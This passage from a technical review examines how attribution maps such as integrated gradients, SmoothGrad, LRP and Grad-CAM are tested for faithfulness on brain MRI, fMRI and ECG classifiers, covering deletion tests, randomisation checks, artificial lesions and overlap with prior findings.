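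Ordering by magnitude mixes voxels that lower the score with voxels that raise it. This has little effect here because the only negative value is small. But with black as both the baseline and the replacement value, the largest attribution by magnitude is −2.4, so the first replacement raises the score from 0.5 to 2.9. The map is correct, but it would fail a test that requires the score to fall. For a magnitude map, it makes more sense to measure the change in either direction, or the loss of accuracy over a mixed group of people.

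The beginning of the curve can also be misleading. Suppose the score is the sum of two voxels, capped at 1, and both voxels equal 1. With a baseline of 0, IG gives each voxel 0.5. Replacing one voxel with 0 leaves the score at 1, so the curve starts flat even though both voxels contributed. Replacing the second as well brings the score down to 0.

### What to put in place of a voxel

A correct map can fail a test that replaces voxels with values different from the baseline's. In the four-voxel example, the hippocampus ranks first in the map made with a healthy baseline. Replacing that voxel with black instead of its healthy value raises the disease score from 0.5 to 1.5, because this network scores missing tissue as shrinkage.

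A brain with thousands of black or uniform grey voxels is also unlike any brain in the training data, so the network's output may change because the image is strange rather than because the deletion removed useful information. Zhang and colleagues built this problem into one of their hand-made pixel-counting networks, in which any unfamiliar colour activates extra channels that feed into the count unpredictably. They conclude from such networks that ordinary deletion tests are unreliable.

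In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tested six attribution methods, including IG, on 5,000 small photographs. They ranked pixels by attribution magnitude and replaced them with the average colour, 5% at a time. Deletion and insertion gave contradictory results, which they think suggests that the two tests may not measure the same thing. The two also test the network on very different images, because the most important part of an insertion curve comes from images that are almost entirely blank.

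#### Retraining

One remedy is to delete the top-ranked voxels from every scan and train a new network on the altered scans, so that it learns from scans with these gaps. This takes a lot of computation, since testing five methods at six deletion levels means training 30 networks. Nielsen and colleagues also object that the new network is not the one that produced the map being tested.

That objection is especially serious for brain scans because brain regions are correlated. If the original network used only the hippocampus, a network retrained without it may reach about the same accuracy from the ventricles, even though the map was right. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks*, add that deletion can destroy information about how features interact. The shape of the gaps can also reveal the diagnosis. If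 the deleted voxels surround the hippocampus in patients but lie elsewhere in controls, a new network can tell the two groups apart from the gaps alone.

#### Healthy tissue and simulated damage

Another remedy is to use replacements that look like brain tissue. *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) argues that blanking patches of a scan leads to unreliable explanations, and proposes a method designed for brain scans. Nigri (2020), in *Visual Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks for MRI Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, calls this method the Swap Test. It replaces parts of the scan with the same parts of a reference scan. If a patient's scan is paired with a healthy reference, a fall in the score shows the effect of undoing the damage there. However, folds and ventricle borders from two people rarely line up, so the patches leave seams.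 Single scattered voxels from another brain would look even less natural, so swapping works better with blocks or whole regions.

*Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2020) takes the opposite approach and adds damage, halving the intensities in a cube to simulate the loss of grey matter. On a healthy person's scan, this should raise the Alzheimer's score most where the network responds to shrinkage. The altered cube resembles disease more than random noise would, although real atrophy doesn't have straight edges.

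#### Small changes

Instead of replacing parts of the image, Nielsen and colleagues add a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to it in small increments and measure how quickly accuracy falls. The altered images stay close to the originals, and the plain gradient performed best. But a small step along the gradient changes a network's output faster than a step of the same size in any other direction, so the test's design favours the gradient over IG.

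### A deletion test on Alzheimer's scans

In *Evaluating the Fidelity of Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks in Alzheimer's Disease*, Hiller, Bader and colleagues (2025) ran a deletion test on MRI scans. They altered parts of the scans in the order given by each of several attribution methods and tracked the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease. The probability fell most steeply when they used the order from IG or DeepLift. This is the most direct evidence that IG can find what an Alzheimer's network uses.

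It is somewhat unclear which other method did well. Dyrba, who co-wrote the study, names LRP and IG as the most faithful methods in *Abschlussbericht für EXPLAINATION*, the final report of the German project behind the study. IG did well in both accounts, so its result seems safer than that of DeepLift or LRP.

Hiller and colleagues stress the role of the reference image. IG and DeepLift both explain the difference between a scan and a reference, so a test that moves voxels toward that same reference measures almost exactly what the two methods calculate. Doing well on such a test shows that the calculation works as intended, but not that the reference was a sensible choice.

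Probabilities flatten near 0 and 1, so the steepness of the curves is also hard to compare between networks, even when the ranking of methods on a single network is sound.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, the researcher computes a map, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and computes the map again. The researcher then also randomises the layers below, one at a time, until no learned weights remain. In the label test, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains the same architecture until it has memorised them. This second network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of the network trained on the true labels.

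"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the weight test in 17 stages to Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For the label test, the smaller networks were trained to over 95% accuracy on shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. In the weight test, maps hardly changed for guided backpropagation or for guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

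The results for IG and input × gradient depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the map values. When they took absolute values, the rank correlation between maps from the original and scrambled networks stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had scrambled several blocks of the network. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. They therefore list IG neither among the methods that passed nor among those that failed.

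#### Why the outline survives

Scrambling the model's weights changes the gradients but not the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which follows the anatomy when the baseline is black. Magnitude and positive-only maps therefore still look like a brain, but the signed maps no longer correlate with the originals, as in the earlier example of two unrelated networks.

Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect by multiplying one image by unrelated sets of random numbers. The products mostly showed the structure of the image, especially when much of the image was black, as it is around a brain. They warn that an analyst could mistake an IG map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate map.

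A convolutional network can also produce outlines without multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 convolution, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient map shows edges whatever the weights are. On a brain scan, the map from an untrained convolutional network could therefore outline the ventricles, and a reader might mistake this for evidence that the network had learned features of ageing or disease.

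The conclusion about magnitudes has influenced later brain research. McClure and colleagues cite it as showing that maps from IG, input × gradient and the guided methods depend too much on the input. They used input × gradient to represent these methods in their fMRI experiments, and noted that LRP and DeepLift are equivalent to it in ReLU networks with a zero baseline and no biases. Biases break this equivalence, as they do for IG, so results for input × gradient can't be assumed to apply to the other methods. McClure and colleagues also point out that evaluations against reference images often ignore negative gradients, even though activity that indicates a different task is also evidence.

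#### Criticism of the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. If an image contains only one object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore combines objects, such as a digit and a shape, in one image and trains one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The test therefore did not favour either method, although guided backpropagation had failed the original version.

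A skull-stripped brain scan resembles the image with one object, so the map's outline should look similar before and after scrambling. The useful comparison is between regions within the brain. A researcher could also train two networks on the same scans for different tasks, such as measuring the ventricles and measuring the hippocampus, and check that their maps differ.

Randomisation tests can detect a map that ignores the network, but passing one is only weak evidence that a map describes the network correctly. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, since any change to the weights would produce a completely different map.

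### Nine methods on fMRI

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, ran both kinds of test on the same networks, using three fMRI datasets. In the first, people either felt heat on the forearm or looked at a photo of a former partner while thinking about the break-up. In the second, people moved a hand, a foot or the tongue. In the third, they remembered pictures. For each trial, the network had to identify the mental state from one three-dimensional map of brain activity.

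| Dataset | People | States | Average test accuracy | Accuracy on new trials after training on shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat and rejection | 58 | 2 | 89.0% | 45.9% |
| Movement | 44 | 5 | 95.6% | 23.5% |
| Memory for pictures | 44 | 4 | 84.5% | 25.0% |

The test set contained every fifth person's trials. The networks had three or four 3D convolutional layers with batch normalisation. The researchers trained ten networks for each dataset, varying the seed and the split between training and validation data. They compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM, input × gradient, IG, DeepLift, LRP and DeepLift SHAP, which averages DeepLift maps over 50 reference scans. For IG, they averaged two maps, one using zeros as the baseline and the other using the average of all inputs.

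#### Faithfulness

The deletion test set the highest-ranked voxels to zero, up to half of the volume, and measured the share deleted when accuracy first fell to chance. Accuracy fell to chance after fewer deletions with IG, DeepLift, DeepLift SHAP, LRP and input × gradient than with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the two guided methods.

Zero is a more natural replacement value here than in a T1-weighted scan, because zero on an activity map means no response to the trial. The test still favours the methods that did well, because setting a voxel to zero in a linear model lowers the output by exactly its input × gradient value, and zero was also one of the two IG baselines.

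Signs may account for part of the gap too. Thomas and colleagues took absolute values for plain gradients and SmoothGrad but kept the signs for IG, DeepLift, LRP and input × gradient. Removing voxels in signed order therefore took out evidence for the correct state first, while removing them in absolute order also took out voxels that counted against it, which can make the correct state easier to recognise. Llorente and colleagues found a similar advantage for signed gradients on photographs. Ranking all nine methods by magnitude as well would show how much of the difference comes from the signs.

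#### Randomisation and plausibility

For the label test, Thomas and colleagues trained networks for 2,000 passes through data with shuffled labels. The networks memorised 85% to 99% of these labels but performed at about chance level on new trials. For the weight test, they used networks with entirely random weights. Maps from plain gradients, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift SHAP changed most across the two tests. IG and DeepLift also did fairly well.

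The measure of similarity was mutual information, or how much knowing the values in one map reduces uncertainty about the values in another. Two maps with the same magnitudes but unrelated signs still share information. The comparison is therefore closer to Adebayo and colleagues' test with absolute values than to their signed test, and it puts methods that multiply by the input, such as IG, at a disadvantage. A signed correlation might have ranked IG higher.

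Thomas and colleagues also compared the maps with a conventional statistical analysis that finds voxels whose activity differs between mental states. Maps from the gradient-based and guided methods resembled its results more closely than maps from the methods that had done best in the deletion test. They attribute this to redundancy. A mental state often changes the activity of a large cluster of voxels, but the network needs only some of them. A faithful map highlights the part the network used, while a sensitivity map covers more of the cluster.

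They recommend IG, DeepLift or DeepLift SHAP for studying how a network decides, and sensitivity methods for studying which brain areas accompany a mental state. The deletion test supports the first recommendation fairly well. The second is harder to justify, because the conventional analysis already finds those areas without a network or an attribution map.

### Heartbeats give a different ranking

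In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attribution methods on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, using a dataset of 873,710 recordings. Their deletion test ranked points by absolute attribution and replaced the top 30% in steps of 1%. They interpolated each new value from neighbouring points and added random noise, to keep the gaps from revealing the diagnosis.

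Performance, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), started above 0.95 for every diagnosis. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method that chose the points | AUROC after replacing 30% |
| --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Plain gradient, input × gradient, DeepLift SHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
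| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad was among the less faithful methods on fMRI but ranked first here, and IG was not in the top four. The weight test, run on one network for atrial fibrillation, also reversed part of the fMRI result. The correlation between original and scrambled maps fell to nearly zero for most methods, including IG, but not for plain gradients, SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation.

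The handling of signs may again be part of the reason. Arends and colleagues used Captum for every method, and Captum returns absolute values for plain gradients by default. Absolute values can preserve a shared pattern even after the signs have become random. If they kept this default, their weight test compared magnitudes for plain gradients but signed values for IG.

### Why the tests disagree

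Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between shares and sensitivity. Suppose a linear network uses two voxels:

| Voxel | Gradient | Difference from baseline | IG value | Effect of restoring the baseline | Typical effect of noise with standard deviation 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |

Both maps are correct, but IG, which ranks voxel A first, does better when the test resets voxels to the baseline, while the gradient, which ranks voxel B first, does better when the test adds noise. The fMRI study set voxels to zero, which suits IG. The electrocardiogram study combined interpolation with noise, which probably suits gradients better, because interpolation changes little where the signal is smooth and noise has the most effect where the network is sensitive. SmoothGrad's success in that study, like its success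 against known targets in Siegel and colleagues' work, therefore doesn't contradict IG's success on fMRI and Alzheimer's scans.

Smoothing can also change the ranking. If a map's highest values are scattered, replacing those voxels in the scan leaves neighbours with nearly the same information, and the model's output may hardly change. If the map is smoothed, whole patches are replaced, and the output can fall more steeply even if the map locates the important voxels less precisely. The random ranking used for comparison should therefore be as smooth as the map.

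A more demanding comparison for IG is a ranking made without the network. The researcher sorts the voxels by how much they differ from the baseline, |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, and runs the same deletion test. With a healthy baseline, this ranking removes the patient's most abnormal voxels first, so it may lower a disease score quickly. If ranking the voxels by the magnitude of their IG values does no better, the test gives no evidence that the gradients improved the ranking.

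All of these tests need scans from people who were not in the training set. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chakroborty, Colafranceschi and Liu, 2025) includes sanity checks in its procedure for comparing maps of Alzheimer's networks, but it divides its 1,300 images at random by scan. If a person has several scans, some can end up in the training set and others in the test set. The network may then rely on features that identify the person instead of signs of the disease, and a map that highlights those features would score well on a deletion test.

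## Testing maps against known answers

The results of deletion and randomisation tests depend on the replacement value and on how the researcher treats signs. In a more direct test, the researcher trains a network on a task where the voxels that carry the information are already known, then checks whether the map highlights them. The table lists three ways to get this ground truth.

| Source of the known answer | Strength | Weakness |
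| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert an artificial signal, such as a lesion, into the scans | The exact position of every inserted voxel is known | The network learns to detect the insertion, which may look nothing like a real disease |
| Construct a prediction target that depends on one region of an unaltered scan | The scans keep their natural appearance | It takes thousands of scans, and the target's clinical meaning is uncertain |
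| Compare the map with earlier anatomical findings | It works for real diseases and existing networks | The findings describe the disease, and the network may use something else |

Even an exact answer shows only where the information is, and a network may use just part of that information. If a scan contains four lesions and any one of them is enough to make the diagnosis, a map that highlights a single lesion may be correct.

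### Scoring the match

Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of all attribution that falls inside the known region R:

RMA = Σ |Aᵢ| over voxels in R / Σ |Aᵢ| over all voxels

Precision is the share of the map's n strongest voxels that lie inside the region, where n is the number of voxels in the region. It depends only on the order of the values.

The two scores can differ greatly for the same map. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and four lesions of equal size that together cover 200 of them.

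| Map | RMA | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same value everywhere | 2% | 2% |
| 5 at every lesion pixel, 1 everywhere else | 9% | 100% |
| 5 in one lesion, very faint noise everywhere else | nearly 100% | about 26% |

The second map looks excellent but has a low RMA because weak background values add up over 9,800 pixels. The third map has low precision, although it would be correct for a network that relies on one lesion. RMA is therefore the fairer score when a network may use only part of the signal, provided the researcher first deals with the background noise.

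Both scores usually use absolute values, as in all the main tests on brain images below. Reversing every sign in a map would then leave its score unchanged, so a high score is no evidence that the signs are right.

### Artificial lesions

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, placed two small round lesions in half of their images. The background was either a slice of a real brain scan or Perlin noise, a computer-generated pattern of soft blobs, and the lesions were in the same positions on both. They trained one network for each background to detect whether an image contained lesions. Average accuracy was 94% on brain slices and 98% on noise.

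The study compared eight attribution methods, not including IG, on 200 images with lesions. Guided backpropagation and two other methods mostly reproduced the background. The plain gradient scored relatively well on both backgrounds, brain slices and noise. LRP with its basic rule, closely related to input × gradient, did well on brain slices but less well on noise. Since the lesions were identical, this difference must come from the background or from what the two networks learned about it. A method's score on one kind of image is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

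Some methods, including the plain gradient and basic LRP, also marked lesions in images that had none, mostly on brain slices. This is worrying for anyone who wants to show such maps to doctors. But maps of lesion-free images are hard to score, because the evidence for "no lesion" is the normal appearance of the whole slice, and no particular set of pixels is the right answer.

Budding and colleagues also found that almost every method scored high on AUROC, including methods whose maps looked poor. The lesions covered only about 0.6% of the image. If 5% of the background pixels rank above every lesion pixel, the AUROC is still 0.95, even though none of the strongest 150 or so pixels is in a lesion.

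#### Round and irregular lesions

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, avoided the problem of lesion-free images by putting lesions in every slice. They took T1-weighted slices from about 1,000 healthy young adults and added three to five light patches resembling white-matter lesions to each slice. The network had to classify the patches as round or irregular. The researchers measured shape by compactness, 4π × area / perimeter², which is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.26 for a strip ten times as long as it is wide. Round lesions had values above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

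Oliveira and colleagues tested IG with a zero baseline alongside several other methods, took absolute values and scored precision. They included only the 2,371 test images that every trained network classified correctly. Most maps highlighted most of the lesions, but individual maps ranged from very good to very poor for every method. They conclude that a map of a single prediction carries a high risk of misinterpretation.

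Some of that spread may come from the score, which could penalize a faithful map for two reasons. All the lesions in a slice had the same shape, so a network could answer correctly from one and ignore the others, as in the third row of the table above. Shape is also visible mainly at a lesion's outline, but the score counts the interior too.

The networks' earlier training also affected the maps. Some networks had first been trained to classify photographs, and others to tell men's brain slices from women's. More accurate networks generally had better maps, but high accuracy does not ensure that a map will find the signal. Among equally accurate networks, those first trained on brain slices had better maps with every attribution method.

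#### How much attribution lands in the lesions

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) reran this benchmark on 128 × 128-pixel slices with a network that was over 90% accurate. The table gives RMA, calculated from their reported error scores, and how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions (0 is perfect). Sobel and Laplace are edge filters that do not use the network.

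| Method | RMA | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 10.6% | 0.101 |
| DeepLift | 10.3% | 0.103 |
| Gradient SHAP | 10.2% | 0.102 |
| Raw gradient | 6.7% | 0.124 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6.7% | 0.124 |
| Sobel filter | 5.0% | 0.137 |
| Laplace filter | 4.4% | 0.131 |

IG scored best on both measures, but its lead over DeepLift and Gradient SHAP is far smaller than the variation between images (a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points in RMA). Its lead over the raw gradient is more convincing. Still, almost 90% of IG's attribution fell outside the lesions. As the second map in the earlier example shows, this can happen even when the lesions are the brightest places in the map, so the figure is mainly a reason not to add up unthresholded magnitudes.

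Gjølbye and colleagues' own method, PatternLocal, did worse than IG on the full maps but had the smallest distance when they kept only values above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). The few strong values left in the gradient-based maps were in the right place only about half the time, so a reader who looks only at the brightest spot in an IG map could easily be misled.

The lesions in these benchmarks are light patches, which probably helps IG, because a black baseline favours light voxels over dark ones. Tissue loss looks dark on a T1-weighted scan, so IG with a black baseline might be much worse at locating it.

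#### Adding a lesion after training

Spagnolo and colleagues trained a network on real multiple sclerosis lesions, then inserted an artificial lesion into healthy white matter. The network detected it, and the SmoothGrad map resembled the maps for real lesions. This method tests the network that researchers want to explain, whereas the other benchmarks train a network to find artificial lesions. A single resemblance is limited evidence, but the procedure is easy enough to repeat in hundreds of places.

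Siegel and colleagues object to inserted signals in general because inserting them turns the task into detecting artificial patterns. Guo and colleagues artificially enlarged the ventricles, which is closer to real anatomy, and IG did best there too. But these changes are still large and have clear borders, unlike slight thinning spread over several lobes.

### Targets that depend on one region

Siegel and colleagues changed what the network had to predict and did not alter the images. They used UK Biobank scans from about 45,000 people and ran tests in four stages, from measurements of a single structure to brain age.

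#### Removing what the whole brain has in common

The first stage used ten regional measurements, such as the volume of the left hippocampus and the thickness of a fold of cortex. These are poor targets in their original form because a network can estimate them from other structures.

To remove this shared information, the researchers collected other measurements of the same people's brains, 99 for targets deep in the brain and 444 for targets in the cortex. They left out everything related to the target. For the left hippocampus, for example, they excluded the volume and intensity of the hippocampus on both sides. They then used principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements in a few combined ones, to find the main patterns of variation. Finally, they predicted the target from these components and kept only the part that the components failed to predict:

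corrected measure = measured value − value predicted from the components

If someone's hippocampus measures 4.0 cm³ and the volume expected from the rest of the brain is 4.3 cm³, the corrected value is −0.3 cm³. The network has to predict this number from the scan.

The researchers chose by eye how many components to remove, looking for the point where the target's correlations with the scan's voxels were concentrated in the right region. They removed 15 to 55 components for volumes and 145 to 425 for cortical areas. Removing 425 components from a set of at most 444 measurements leaves a very abstract target.

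#### The masking check

To confirm that the information was in the target region, Siegel and colleagues set that region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the masked scans. The table gives R², the share of variation between people that a network predicted.

| Target | Original measure | Corrected measure | Corrected measure, region masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pallidum, intensity | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
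| Caudate, volume | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The check worked for every target except the brain stem. Siegel and colleagues attribute this exception to the brain stem's extensive connections and its large, well-defined shape. They give the margin masked around each region as 20 mm in one part of the paper and 2 mm in another. If the margin was 20 mm, the check would show only that the information lies within 20 mm of the structure.

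Masking shows that the network needs the target region, but not that it uses only that region. A corrected measure is a comparison with the rest of the brain, so other regions may still help as suppressor variables. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a useful biomedical map should concentrate on the target. That goal is reasonable, but some of the "false positives" in their benchmark could still be faithful to what the network uses. Training another network on the target region alone would help settle this. If its R² matched that of the network trained on the full scan, attributions elsewhere would be much harder to defend.

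#### Artificial diseases, lesion load and brain age

The second stage used two artificial diseases, each combining two corrected measures. In one, "patients" had a large gyrus rectus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe, and a small caudate, a structure deep in the brain. In the other, they had a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus. "Large" and "thick" meant above the 60th percentile, and "small" meant at or below the 40th. The researchers excluded everyone between these limits on either measure. About a quarter of the remaining 29,000 people were patients.

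The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly. A network that used only one of the two regions could classify at most about 75% correctly, because it could rule out the half of people with the wrong value in that region but would have to guess for the other half. Both networks did better than that, so a good map should highlight both regions.

In the third stage, a network predicted the volume of white-matter lesions from FLAIR scans, with an R² of 0.93. The known answer was each person's lesion outline, drawn by software. This is the most clinically realistic stage, though the outlines may contain errors. The researchers also did not remove brain-wide variance from the target, so a network could improve its predictions slightly by using other signs of ageing.

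The fourth stage, brain age, has no known answer. The researchers ranked 101 regions in each person's map and compared the top 17 with 17 regions that an earlier analysis of several samples had linked to ageing. Choosing regions at random would give an overlap of about 17%. The comparison is a weak test of whether a map is right because the reference list is so broad, including the cerebral cortex, the cerebral white matter, the cerebellum, the brain stem, most deep structures and the ventricles.

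#### Results

Siegel and colleagues used RMA throughout and added two scores for the single-region targets. The true-positive rate is the percentage of cases in which the target was among the map's three highest-ranked regions. The false-positive rate is the percentage of cases in which the map had values more than 2 cm from the target that were above the 99th percentile of the values within 2 cm. The table covers eight targets and leaves out the brain stem and ventricle.

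| Target | SmoothGrad, true positives | Grad-CAM, true positives | SmoothGrad, false positives | Four LRP variants, false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pallidum, intensity | 99% | 71% | 1% | 11–45% |
| Putamen, intensity | 99% | 0% | 1% | 26–48% |
| Caudate, volume | 100% | 84% | 0% | 29–59% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 99% | 6% | 0% | 41–72% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 99% | 0% | 4% | 86–99% |
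| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 100% | 14% | 22% | 63–86% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 99% | 68% | 5% | 23–35% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 99% | 61% | 2% | 8–22% |

SmoothGrad found the right region almost every time. Grad-CAM's success varied widely between targets, and taking its maps from earlier, finer layers of the network did not fix this. Siegel and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM is suited to large objects that a network assembles from simpler parts, whereas a lesion may be only a few unusually bright voxels. A different architecture, DenseNet-121, gave the same overall pattern.

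LRP's false positives are especially relevant to the question of negative values, because Siegel and colleagues suggest that its usual rules downweight or discard contributions that lower the output. This may help to outline an object in a photograph, but in regression, contributions that lower the prediction are as much a part of the answer as those that raise it. Input × gradient, which keeps both kinds of contribution, did well.

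Their false-positive rates allow a rough check of this explanation. Two of the LRP variants discard negative contributions in nearly every layer, and two keep them with a lower weight. The variants that keep them had lower false-positive rates in 13 of 16 matched comparisons, but the average differences were small (54% against 56% in one pair and 36% against 42% in the other). Using a first-layer rule that ignores voxel intensities made a bigger difference, lowering the average rate from 54% to 36% when negative contributions were kept and from 56% to 42% when they were discarded. Discarding negative values may therefore contribute to LRP's errors, but the handling of intensities seems to matter more.

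#### What the benchmark means for integrated gradients

Siegel and colleagues did not test integrated gradients. The closest methods in their benchmark were input × gradient and DeepLift, which used the average of 10,000 training scans as its reference. Both did well, and Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad mainly because they object to the baselines of the other two.

IG would probably do well on the same targets, since it is built from the same gradients and, like DeepLift, compares the scan with a reference. This prediction is untested, though, and IG also evaluates gradients at blended images that look unlike any real brain, which could add noise that the other two methods avoid. Adding IG to the benchmark with a black baseline and an average-brain baseline would test this directly, and the networks and targets already exist.

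The results also can't be used to choose between signed and positive-only maps. For the brain scans, the researchers took absolute values before scoring. For a comparison with photographs, they summed the colour channels and then kept only positive values, because the known answer was the outline of the object named by the label.

The ranking reversed on 7,769 photographs, where LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did less well. Siegel and colleagues see this as evidence that LRP and Grad-CAM are tailored to photographs. That may be true, but the study also handled negative values differently for the photographs. A gradient can be negative inside an object because the object is dark, so the positive-only filter may have removed correct parts of the SmoothGrad maps while leaving Grad-CAM, which has no negative values, unchanged. Scoring the photographs with absolute values would separate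 the two explanations.

### Comparing a map with earlier findings

Artificial targets can't show whether a method finds the effects of Alzheimer's disease. *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2022) compared maps with a reference that combined 77 existing studies of grey-matter loss, with 773 reported locations and 3,817 participants. To build the reference, software blurred each reported location and marked the places where the studies agreed more than expected by chance.

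They trained networks on T1-weighted scans of 250 people with Alzheimer's disease and 252 controls. The best design was right 87% of the time. Before training, they removed the white matter and ventricles from the scans. This prevented the network from using fluid-filled spaces and confined the maps to roughly the same tissue as the reference.

For each of the 502 people, they computed maps with a network that had not trained on that person's scan. They used IG with a black baseline, LRP with β = 0.5 and guided Grad-CAM. Their description of IG mentions averaging the gradients along the path but not multiplying by the voxel's intensity. Without that multiplication, the result would be an average sensitivity and would not divide the output among the voxels.

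The researchers averaged the maps over people and took absolute values. They then tried 50 thresholds at each of 17 smoothing settings (16 widths and no smoothing), which gave 850 versions of each method's map. For each method, the table shows the version with the highest Dice overlap with the reference. It also includes the weights of a support vector machine (SVM) for comparison.

| Map | Best Dice overlap | Smoothing (FWHM) |
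| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm |
| LRP | 0.502 | 7 mm |
| SVM weights | 0.479 | 12 mm |

IG came first and needed the least smoothing, and all three methods focused on the hippocampus. But its 0.01 lead over guided Grad-CAM is too small to support a ranking, especially without a measure of uncertainty. Smoothing also raised IG's overlap by up to 0.19, far more than the gap between any two methods in the table.

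Selecting the best of 850 versions biases every score upward, because the researchers used the reference to choose the settings. Wang and colleagues defend the search by arguing that the reference contains an unknown amount of blur. It would be fairer to choose the settings on half of the participants and compute the overlap on the other half, or to choose them with a reference for a different disease.

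They also tested the methods on 10,000 noisy artificial images, half of which had the hippocampus brightened by a random amount. When all the images came from one person's scan, the best Dice overlap was 0.703 for IG and 0.694 for the SVM. When they came from 250 people, it was 0.804 for IG and 0.766 for LRP, the next best. These results support IG's ability to find a local signal, but a brighter region suits IG's black baseline, and real shrinkage makes the hippocampus darker on these scans.

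*Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, a later conference abstract by Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), reports an overlap of only 0.363 for the SVM's activation patterns, which show how each voxel varies with the classifier's output. These patterns matched the reference worse than the SVM's weights did. One would expect the opposite, because the patterns are closer to what studies of grey-matter loss measure. Overlap may therefore depend as much on how concentrated a map is as on whether it shows the disease.

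#### When the overlap is built in

Comparisons with the literature can easily become circular, as in *SLIM-Brain* (2025), which presents an fMRI model. The paper starts with maps from Neurosynth, a database that combines thousands of fMRI studies and marks the locations they report most consistently for a term such as "ADHD". It feeds these maps into the model as if they were scans and computes IG against an all-zero baseline, to see whether the model's representations match established findings.

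With this baseline, any voxel that is zero in the Neurosynth map is also zero in the attribution map, whatever the model has learned. Attributions can appear only where the literature reports something, so their location is very weak evidence about the model. Computing maps for real patients and comparing those with Neurosynth would be a more informative test.

#### What overlap can prove

Overlap between a map and the regions reported in the literature is good evidence against a gross error. If an Alzheimer's map highlighted no part of the temporal lobes, it would be sensible to check the scan alignment, the class order and the code before looking for a new biological explanation.

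Overlap with the reference is weaker evidence that the map describes the network, because a method that marks the borders of the hippocampus in any brain could produce the same overlap. To rule this out, the researcher needs maps from untrained networks and from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses, with the same smoothing and search for the best threshold. If those maps reach a Dice overlap of 0.45, a score of 0.55 for the trained network is not very impressive. Simple maps are also useful for comparison. If the reference covers 20% of the grey matter, a map that marks all of the grey matter has an overlap of 0.33.

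Low overlap is just as ambiguous. The network may need only part of the affected tissue, or it may be using a real effect that earlier studies missed or something unrelated to the disease. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) found that attribution maps passed a sanity check but located tumours poorly, although the classifiers were about 95% accurate. Tumour type was also linked to the source of the scans in that dataset, so maps that missed the tumours may have been wrong, or they may have correctly shown that the networks relied on differences between sources.

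Oliveira and colleagues raise a similar objection to using experts' annotations as ground truth. Experts can miss patterns that a network detects, and they can believe mistaken claims from the studies they have read. Scoring maps by their agreement with experts or the literature therefore penalises a method for revealing anything new.

Ranking attribution methods by overlap can also mislead because, as in the fMRI comparison by Thomas and colleagues, the method with the highest overlap may cover more of the affected tissue than the network uses. The masking check can avoid this problem. If a classifier retrained without the reference regions does no better than chance, the network must depend on those regions, and a map that omits them is wrong.

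## From the map to a statement about the brain

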